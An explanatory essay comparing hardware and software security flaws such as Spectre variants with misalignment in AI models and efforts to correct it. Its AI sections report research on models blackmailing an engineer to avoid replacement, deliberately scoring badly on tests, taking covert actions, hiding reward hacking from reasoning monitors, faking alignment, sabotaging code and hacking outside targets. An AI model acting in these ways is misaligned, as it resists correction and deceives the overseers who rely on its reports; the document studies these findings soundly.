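Safe RET cleans the list of returns immediately before the kernel uses it. On AMD's Zen 2 chips, only two instructions separate the cleaning from the use. Trujillo and Yan got into that gap with interrupts, which make the processor pause to deal with something else, such as a timer that any program can set. They slowed the two instructions down by pushing them out of the cache, and 5 to 12 percent of their interrupts then arrived in the gap. The kernel's handling of those interrupts let them spoil the list again.

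Their attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second, with 92 percent accuracy. At that speed, copying 16 gigabytes of memory would take over 90 years, but copying a scrambled password of about 100 bytes takes less than 20 seconds once the attacker knows where it is. The researchers found the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts. Finding it took about 18 minutes.

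They told AMD on 5 February 2026, and two AMD engineers had a Linux patch by 2 June, 117 days later. The patch makes the kernel behave as if Safe RET had already finished when an interrupt arrives in the gap. Intel decided it needed no new measure. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) describes the behaviour as related to attacks that the company's existing guidance covers, and Intel says it has seen no complete real-world attack on its chips.

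Intel is right that nobody has demonstrated a full leak on its processors, but its guidance is a weaker defence. Trujillo and Yan note that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the technique. They caused wrong predictions in the kernel on two Intel processors, in 0.22 and 0.037 percent of attempts. A real attack would also need suitable kernel code that leaks data, which earlier researchers have found. The fix may also be harder on Intel. MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains that cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt could make the Intel attack more reliable, because the attack depends on the interrupt leaving the same state every time. A dedicated instruction on newer Intel chips seems to help.

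VUSec published *Branch Target Reuse* in September 2026. Browsers and kernels often translate a program into machine code while it runs, then delete the code and reuse the space. The processor may keep a prediction that points into the old code. When new code occupies the same space, the prediction can send the processor into the middle of it, skipping a safety step such as index masking. VUSec used this to read Linux kernel memory at 8 bytes a second. Chip makers replied that software should use the processor's existing instructions for erasing predictions. Linux now erases the predictions on every core when it reuses such space.

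VUSec also found that an attack on Firefox was feasible and would leak perhaps tens of bytes a second, though it had not built a complete one. Firefox had not yet fully introduced site isolation, so a malicious page could share a process with another tab. Mozilla could fix hundreds of ordinary bugs in a month, but separating every site requires changing how the whole browser works.

These two attacks were thousands of times slower than the fastest one of 2025, which may mean the defences are making attacks harder. But the researchers attacked different software by different methods, so the speeds are hard to compare. Attackers also don't need much speed if they know what they want to read.

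### Designs that would remove the leak

A processor that never ran ahead would not have Spectre, but it would be much slower. Another design would let the processor run ahead but hold back any instruction that depends on a value from an unconfirmed path. In the palette example, the processor could read the secret byte early but would not use it to choose the next entry until the palette's length arrived. This would still slow programs somewhat, because they often use one value to find the next.

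Kocher and colleagues considered a simpler change, which would keep early reads out of the cache until the processor confirmed its prediction. They judged it insufficient because discarded work also affects the memory connections and the arithmetic units, and an attacker can time those instead. They argued that, in the longer term, the published rules for each type of processor should include what its timing may reveal. Programmers would then know what they had to protect, and chip makers would have a standard to meet.

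Other proposals apply defences only where they seem necessary. PerSpectron describes two that would need new hardware. One would insert barriers only when a program's behaviour suggests danger, which should slow programs only slightly. The other, SpecCFI, would let the processor predict jumps only to a small set of permitted locations, and would protect those locations with barriers. PerSpectron's own proposal is a detector that looks for signs of an attack, and it suggests switching on defences that slow the processor only when the detector raises an alarm. That would avoid the slowdown most of the time, but an attack that the detector missed would face weaker defences.

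Mathematical proof can help, but it has limits. Mcilroy and colleagues proved that their masking worked in their model of a processor, but the model leaves out many features of real processors, and chip makers keep the details of their predictors secret. *CCX* (2026), a paper on protected programs for Arm chips, warns that most hardware countermeasures "have proven insufficient over time".

Spectre also affects newer types of processor, including some based on RISC-V, an open standard that any company can use to design chips. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that two RISC-V designs already on sale were vulnerable to all the major forms of Spectre, and that researchers read kernel memory from one at 338 bytes a second. Some people had hoped that RISC-V's simpler designs would be safer. Defences for older processors can't simply be copied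 across, because RISC-V chips vary so much. Linux developers have accepted some fixes.

### Harm so far

None of these researchers or companies reports a Spectre attack on a real victim. In 2026 researchers attacked Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code from many customers side by side, and showed that it did not separate their code well enough. The researchers accessed no customer data. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare improved the separation, added other barriers and found no signs of attacks over the previous three years.

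The lack of known victims is encouraging but doesn't prove that there are none. Spectre only reads data, so an attack doesn't have to damage anything or leave a file behind, and a victim whose password leaked might blame something else. But such attacks are probably rare, if they happen at all, because the attacker usually needs to run code on the victim's machine, know a lot about its processor and software, and accept slow and unreliable results. As with zero-days, it is usually easier to get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server.

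Spectre is most dangerous where untrusted code runs on the same machine as secret data, as in browsers and cloud services. On a home computer that otherwise runs only trusted programs, the browser is the main concern. A company can remove the risk from other cloud customers by renting a server that it shares with nobody, but this costs more.

### Why the chips stayed on sale

Chip makers kept selling vulnerable processors after January 2018, and most buyers had little choice. Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and others reported affected products. Simple chips that don't run instructions speculatively were safe from Spectre, but too slow for demanding work such as running a busy server.

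Stopping sales would also have done little for security. Billions of affected chips were already in use, and people would have kept them longer. Newer processors have more protection, such as automatic limits on prediction, so a company that replaced an old server usually became safer even though the new one still had the flaw.

The case against the industry is that it created the problem and had reasons to leave much of it to others. Kocher and colleagues blamed a long-standing focus on speed and wrote that designers needed to revisit their choices as the costs of insecurity rose. A faster chip sells better, while customers bear most of the risk of a leak and software developers do much of the repair work. The chip makers' response to Branch Target Reuse followed this pattern. Nobody could know in 2018, either, that years would pass without a known attack.

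It was probably reasonable to keep selling the chips, because partial defences existed, no safer product ran at a similar speed, and the people most at risk could reduce their exposure. This depends on chip makers continuing to repair what they can and telling customers what remains unfixed. AMD repaired what it could for interrupt injection but informed customers poorly. The Hacker News (2026) found that AMD's bulletin of 6 August listed the affected processors but not a CVE number or the Linux version that contained the fix. Administrators could confirm that a server was safe only if they knew the name of the patch and searched for it.

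## Misbehaviour found in AI models and the attempts to correct it

An administrator can check whether a server has AMD's fix for interrupt injection by searching for the patch, but the developer of an AI model has no equivalent to search for. Training sets a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and people can rarely identify the ones that cause an unwanted behaviour and change them as a programmer would change a faulty line of code. Developers therefore learn whether a correction worked mainly by testing the model again. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, they published what they had detected, what they changed and how they checked the result.

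### How people detect misalignment

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. Given the image library, the model might write a patch that rejects only the one oversized picture size in the tests. It would earn its reward while leaving the flaw in place. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut. A model that learns such shortcuts in training may keep taking them when customers use it.

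The developer could detect the habit with a behaviour test, which puts the model in many situations where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. Testers often stage a temptation, called a honeypot. These tests measure the behaviour itself, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The developer could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce while they work on a problem. Here it might contain a remark that the tests use only one picture size. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read the reasoning that a stronger model, o3-mini, produced while writing code. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only o3-mini's actions and answers. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that some misbehaviour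 still goes unnoticed and that the method may be fragile, because developers' choices can make the reasoning less informative.

A third way is to inspect the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. Anthropic's researchers translate these lists into words with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, which here show how much the model's later activity would change if each number at an earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts and apply the average to the list they want to read. This produces a set of words that roughly indicate what the model is representing at that point. In the image library example, words about cheating might appear even if the model had written nothing about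 a shortcut.

Some positions produce very noisy tables, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method that sorts the activity into groups, calculates a table for each group and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

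### How people change a model

Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining). They then turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

The easiest way to correct a finished model is to train it further on examples of good behaviour. Developers can also change the data that shaped the model's expectations, for instance by adding documents about how an AI should act. Retraining from an earlier copy without whatever caused the problem costs more, but it removes the cause instead of countering its effects. A filter outside the model, such as a second model that blocks harmful actions, mitigates the problem without correcting the model itself.

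Knowing which stage of training produced a problem helps in correcting it. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes an experiment in which researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to a pretrained version of Gemini. Most of the safety-related traits they examined seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

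### Blackmail in Anthropic's staged scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, according to an Anthropic safety document quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other companies, and found similar behaviour in several of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs.

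Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the misbehaviour before choosing a correction. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it or had failed to discourage something learned in pretraining, and concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations in which the model only talked, whereas in the blackmail tests it acted on its own with tools such as email. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

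As an obvious first correction, the researchers generated thousands of temptations similar to the test scenarios, kept the responses in which the model resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over staged chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

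| Training added | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Examples that gave good reasons for the right action worked much better than examples of the action alone, which did little. In the last row, the person in the conversation faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This training material is quite unlike the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much material that resembled the tests. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

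Training on temptations that resembled the tests did not improve results on Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour in unfamiliar scenarios. The model trained on the advice conversations had the best overall score of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like temptations risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This training resembles the narrow patch to the image library.

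Anthropic had already used the riskier method in two products, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the next model.

The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations about AI. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were aimed at blackmail. In one set of experiments, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. The researchers then put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. The versions that had received the earlier training behaved better than the others throughout, so reinforcement learning did not quickly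 erase the improvement.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the tests. This is a large improvement, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had practised on similar scenarios and later models may have read about the tests in their training data. The experiments in the table avoid this second problem because they used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenarios.

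A result of no misbehaviour leaves some doubt even if the model has never seen the test. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or about 6,000 cases in a million similar situations. That limit applies only to the scenario tested. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

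In a later Anthropic study of simulated workplaces, models altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. The study also reports substantial progress by Anthropic on the original blackmail tests. In 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from that year, lists three occasions on which a Claude model began hacking outside targets during a test, along with unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents involve different behaviour, so they don't mean that the blackmail correction failed, but they are a reason not to treat success on one kind of test as evidence about the whole model.

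### Training against covert behaviour at OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The study measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, OpenAI's model o3 came across a document suggesting that its developers would not release it if it scored too well in chemistry, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

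The researchers wrote a short set of principles under which the model should not act covertly and should tell people when its instructions conflicted. They then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to recall these principles and reason about them before acting, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. They tested the trained models on more than 180 scenarios, in 26 groups, that differed from the training examples.

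| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is about a thirtyfold fall in both models. The tests were unlike the training, so the models had learned more than a few specific refusals. But further searching found serious misbehaviour in a small number of cases.

After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. To see whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when it mentioned a test and more often when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the fall in covert actions came from the models recognising tests better, not from a change in what they would do elsewhere.

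If training also makes a model better at recognising tests, testers can overestimate how much it reduces covert behaviour. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 35 percent of tests and acts covertly in 20 percent of the others, so testers measure a rate of 13 percent. After training, it recognises 80 percent and acts covertly in 2 percent of the others, so testers measure 0.4 percent. The testers would report about a thirtyfold reduction, although covert behaviour fell only tenfold in situations the model does not recognise as tests.

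Recognition alone could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised at least 97 percent of the tests after the training. That would be hard to do across 180 varied scenarios, so the training probably changed the behaviour as well. But the study could measure only what the models wrote, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Anthropic's blackmail study had already found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but a newer model may notice details that an older one missed, so the same tests can become less informative.

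OpenAI and Apollo Research relied on the models' written reasoning both to train them to think about the principles and to find out what they believed about the tests. The researchers warn that this will become harder if models stop reasoning in ordinary English. Google's experience the following year showed another way this evidence can be lost.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published when Google released the model in October 2026, describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google sells, according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

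Over the run, words and phrases associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. Someone reading only the reasoning could therefore have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many it took. Its reasoning mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. Someone reading the reasoning carefully would think shortcuts had fallen by about 10 percent, when they had risen by 26 percent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would be further off, since those fell by 61 percent. The model seems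 to have described many of the shortcuts it still mentioned in less obvious language.

Training had this effect because the model could avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, earning 0.5 points on average, and a shortcut earns 1. If the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8, a shortcut that the model writes about earns only 0.2, which is less than honest work earns. But a shortcut that it doesn't mention still earns the full point. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns more points more likely, so the model moves towards unmentioned shortcuts, and it can do this without any plan to deceive.

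If the penalty depended on the solution instead, and a checker caught 90 percent of shortcuts whether or not the model mentioned them, a shortcut would earn 0.28 on average and honest work would earn more. The penalty would then correct the behaviour and leave the reasoning as a separate source of evidence. A checker that good would be hard to build, since developers often turn to the reasoning because they cannot tell from the solution alone whether the model took a shortcut.

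In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than some other effect of long training, caused the change. However, a single small run cannot show how strong the effect would be in a full-sized model. Google says that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

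OpenAI had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment. When its researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that their monitor judged clean, the model behaved better at first, but with more of this training it learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes from such results that developers should train a model only on its final output and never on the method people use to detect misbehaviour. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

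Companies can break a rule like this by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a forum post, discusses three incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning. Its author worries that such mistakes will become more likely as companies hand more of the work of building models to AI, which may miss them. Some models may also need little training to keep things out of their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it did not yet exist.

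### Corrections that began with a cause

In Google's accident, the developers trained against a sign of the misbehaviour. Corrections seem to work better when researchers first find out why a model misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues did this for blackmail, and a second Anthropic study is another example.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic actually uses. As they expected, it learned to take shortcuts, but it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful plans, and tried to sabotage the code for the study itself. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which consists of conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked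 on tasks by itself, so a developer who ran only the conversational tests would have wrongly concluded that the model was corrected.

Several changes did work. The researchers could prevent the shortcuts, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that shortcuts were acceptable. To use the last method, called inoculation, in the image library task, the developer would add an instruction saying that the model may do whatever makes the tests pass. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, an online summary of the study, reports that the model still learns to take shortcuts but no longer becomes misaligned in other ways. This is probably because it is following an instruction when it cheats, so it does not learn to be the kind of AI that breaks rules.

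Inoculation therefore cuts the link between a small fault and a large one without removing the small one. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the same link outside Anthropic's systems and found it in part. They released their code and some of their models, so others can test corrections on those models.

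The evidence that such corrections last is promising but limited. Anthropic's reduction in blackmail persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness and so was likely to help maintain the improvement. A harder test would be training that rewards results and leaves openings for shortcuts, as coding tasks often do. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would reduce reward hacking in such conditions, and say developers also need to make sure the rewards fit the behaviour they want. Anthropic seems to have acted on a similar concern in 2026, when it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after examining what its models were learning from it.

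### Reading models from the inside

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle help with both problems that weaken these checks, by revealing that a model has recognised a test or is taking a shortcut it doesn't mention. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely how models work by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

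Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both results could occur without anyone training against the reasoning, because a more capable model can do more of the work without writing it down.

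Developers also have to explain a growing number of incidents, including some in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. The answers could show them what to change in training, as the study of the blackmail cases did.

According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools on models in use. The team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary defence, so for now they supplement behaviour tests and the reading of written reasoning. Developers will also have to decide how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Training the model until the alarms stop may teach it to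 represent its shortcuts in a form that the monitor cannot read.

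## How far misalignment in a model resembles an unpatched flaw

Misalignment may be harder to fix than a security flaw in one respect, because a model that developers train against a monitor might learn to evade it, while a patch can't learn to evade the test that checks it. Other differences make the AI developer's work easier. Past security cases ended very differently, so the lessons for AI depend on which of them misalignment resembles.

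### The seven security cases compared

| Case | What held up repair | Who had to do the work | Was the fix complete? | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US vulnerability database | Describing each flaw | NIST's analysts | NIST doesn't write fixes | Over 27,000 records were waiting at the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's scan of open-source software | Review, then patching | Maintainers, often volunteers | Known patches for 12% of reports | Attackers used 2 of 442 published flaws |
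| curl | Judging whether reports mattered | A small team that owns the code | Yes, for most confirmed flaws | The team took no reports for a month |
| Firefox | Engineers' time | Mozilla, with over 100 contributors | Yes, for each flaw fixed | Security work displaced other work |
| Installing patches in companies and public bodies | Finding and updating every machine | Organisations using other people's software | 26% of KEV flaws fully fixed in 2025 | Flaws gave attackers their way in for 31% of breaches |
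| PHP2Shell | Agreeing on a design for the fix | PHP's developers, then server owners | Yes, once installed | Attackers apparently took over 25 servers |
| Spectre | No known design that is both fast and safe | Chip makers and software developers | No | No known victims |

The gap between finding and fixing was smallest at Mozilla, which searched its own code and had the staff to repair it. Ownership and staff usually go together, but two cases partly separate them, and in both, owning the code was not enough. The curl team owns its code but is small, and it kept up only by giving up feature work and rest. PHP's developers left a memory problem in their own code unfixed for two years. Once the PHP Foundation paid several people to work on it full time, the fix took 71 days.

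Spectre is the one case where the gap between finding and fixing has been permanent so far, and its fault lies in the design. Some design faults are easier to remove. Mozilla could block a whole class of sandbox escapes by freezing Firefox's prototypes, presumably because few legitimate programs needed to change them. Chip makers can't remove speculative execution, because much of a chip's speed comes from it.

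Like Mozilla, AI developers own what they have to repair and employ people to repair it. Their chances of fixing misalignment therefore depend mostly on what kind of fault it is.

### What counts as a fault

An image library should clearly never write beyond the memory it has set aside. Mozilla relies on rules like this one to treat any serious memory error as a vulnerability without debate. In other programs the rules are less clear, and the curl team spends much of its time deciding whether a reported bug matters. The chips affected by Spectre followed their makers' published rules, but those rules didn't cover what an attacker could learn from timing.

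AI developers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in its constitution. Blackmail clearly violates such a document, but people could disagree about whether reporting a user's crime to the police does. Developers also have to turn the document into rewards they can measure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The reward worked as its designers wrote it, much as the chips followed their published rules.

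A clearer document would solve only part of the problem. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want, and thinks the difficulty lies in getting them to pursue it. The maintainer of the image library doesn't face this difficulty, because the program will run whatever check the maintainer adds. Misalignment is therefore harder to repair than an ordinary flaw, and more closely resembles Spectre.

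### Where the fault is

The image library's flaw is on one line, and anyone can read the new line that fixes it. Researchers can also explain exactly how Spectre works, although they can't remove it. With a trained model, people often know only that it misbehaves. Carlsmith points out that engineers make bridges and planes safe partly by understanding the principles that govern each part, while AI developers can train a model without understanding how it works.

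Developers can change a model's faulty behavior without knowing where in the model the fault lies. Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail by training on a small set of conversations, without having to find the weights responsible.

Developers can also change a model's behavior with arithmetic. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), explains that they can train a copy of a model on one task and record how much each number in it changes. Adding those changes to a model makes it better at the task, and subtracting them makes it worse. Suppose a developer trains a copy to take more shortcuts, and one number rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Subtracting that 0.06 from the original gives 0.44, and doing the same for every other number should make the model take fewer shortcuts. It might also get worse at something else that depends on the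 same numbers, so the developer would have to test it again.

A model is therefore easier to change than a Spectre-affected chip, and often easier than a large program, where one change can require months of work on the surrounding code. But nobody can check a change to a model by reading it, so the developer depends much more on tests.

### Whether a test can confirm the repair

A patch to the image library can be too narrow and still pass its test, but the test gives the same result every time. Researchers can also rerun a Spectre attack on a repaired machine and measure how much data the machine leaks.

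Tests measure how often a model misbehaves, but the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms could multiply. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the new organism's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop multiplying there. When Ofria varied the test so that they couldn't recognise it, they evolved to pause at random, which got some of them through the test.

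Different aims can also produce the same test results. *IABIED Book Review*, an online review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that researchers trained in 2022 to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. No test with the coin in its usual place could have shown that the AI had learned the wrong aim.

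Moving the coin during training fixes that problem, and varied training helped in Anthropic's studies too. But someone first has to think of moving the coin, which makes a correction harder to confirm than a patch. Confirming one is even harder than measuring a Spectre mitigation, because a model, unlike a chip, can behave better when it recognises a test.

### Separate flaws or one general tendency

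Firefox had hundreds of separate flaws, and fixing one usually didn't affect the others. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed. That holds for anyone who updates, because Mozilla builds each new version from the repaired code.

Different kinds of misbehaviour in a model seem to be more connected than software and hardware flaws are. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied learned to take shortcuts and then misbehaved in other ways too. This makes a small mistake in training more dangerous, but one good correction can also improve many kinds of behaviour, as training on advice conversations did at Anthropic. Training on temptations like those in the tests didn't have this broad effect, though.

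The number of unfixed problems therefore matters less for AI. A maintainer with 40 flaws to patch has roughly four times as much work as one with 10. An AI developer whose tests reveal 40 kinds of misbehaviour might remove most of them with one change to the training, or might find that no known change removes them. A maintainer can clear a backlog by hiring more people to write patches, but more staff help an AI developer only if someone discovers a method that works.

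Misalignment is like Spectre in that one cause can lie behind many problems. It may be easier to fix than Spectre because training sometimes corrects the cause. But developers usually train a new model instead of extending the old one, so they have to apply each correction again and check that it still works. Anthropic seems to have managed this in correcting its models' tendency to blackmail.

### The model as its own attacker

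An unpatched software flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it, and attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws. A misaligned model can act without an outside attacker, as Claude models did when they began hacking real targets during security tests. Leaving a capable misaligned model unrepaired can therefore be riskier than leaving a flaw unpatched, especially if people give the model access to important systems.

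Carlsmith has another reason for thinking computer security may be the closest comparison. A capable AI with its own aims might try to look safer than it is, unlike a plane or a nuclear plant, and security professionals are used to opponents who look for weaknesses in whatever they build. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, makes the same comparison and quotes Schneier's view that security means thinking about "how things can be made to fail".

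Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the comparison in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. A website could protect its users' passwords by hiding the file that holds them, or by encrypting the file and hiding the key. Yudkowsky calls this ordinary paranoia, because the designer imagines attacks and blocks each one. A better design stores only a hash of each password. The website can still check passwords, but a thief can't log in with the file's contents, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file.

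Yudkowsky would design advanced AI in the same way. He would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer had checked it, so that safety wouldn't depend on assuming that it can't become much more capable overnight while nobody is watching. He would also let it use only methods that people had approved, instead of trying to list every forbidden one. Mozilla's frozen prototypes are a defence of this kind, since they work whether or not anyone has thought of a particular attack.

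Rare faults are Yudkowsky's main reason for caution. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of triggering the fault, so ordinary use would never reveal it. An attacker who understands the program might find such an input in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from the search for such inputs, whether or not an enemy is conducting it.

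### Pope's objection

Pope doubts that experience in security is a good guide to machine learning, which has surprising properties. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a model barely affects its performance, while swapping two steps of an encryption method can ruin it. Researchers can join parts of different models without further training. Making a model larger often makes it more reliable, whereas larger programs usually have more flaws.

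These examples are good evidence that a model's abilities can survive rough handling, but weaker evidence about its aims, because a model can stay just as capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

Pope also argues that training has no attacker. If a security product stops 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it stops almost none. If a training method produced a model with good values 99 percent of the time, it would keep working about as well, because the training algorithm doesn't search for ways around it. Users do try to trick models into breaking their rules, but the model itself isn't one of the attackers. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. He concludes that developers should avoid creating one and don't need a method that would withstand it.

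Yudkowsky agrees about the goal but thinks it is much harder to reach. His argument doesn't depend on there being an attacker, because training is itself a search for whatever earns the most reward. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning supports him, since the model learned to leave more of its shortcuts out of its reasoning even though nobody was plotting against the developers. The penalty lost much of its value during a single training run, as a security product might when attackers adapt.

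Anthropic's correction for blackmail fits Pope's view better. Its effect lasted through later reinforcement learning, where nothing rewarded the model for getting around it. The dispute may therefore depend on whether a model can get more reward by avoiding a correction than by behaving well. If it can, training will tend to weaken the correction, and experience from security applies. Otherwise the correction may last, although reward hacking shows how easily developers reward bad behavior by mistake.

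Pope adds that nobody would want to raise children with a security expert's suspicion. One reply to the essay is that teachers do something similar when they carefully design many examples so that pupils infer the right rule. The varied examples that helped in Anthropic's training are closer to this teaching than to a patch or a locked door.

### Whether safety can come later

People usually correct a model after they have built most of it. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky's security expert says that developers can't add robustness to software as an afterthought. The expert estimates that a secure version of a new kind of system would take at least 50 percent or two years longer to develop, whichever is less. *Security Mindset*, a forum post by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, warns that neither security nor alignment happens by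 accident.

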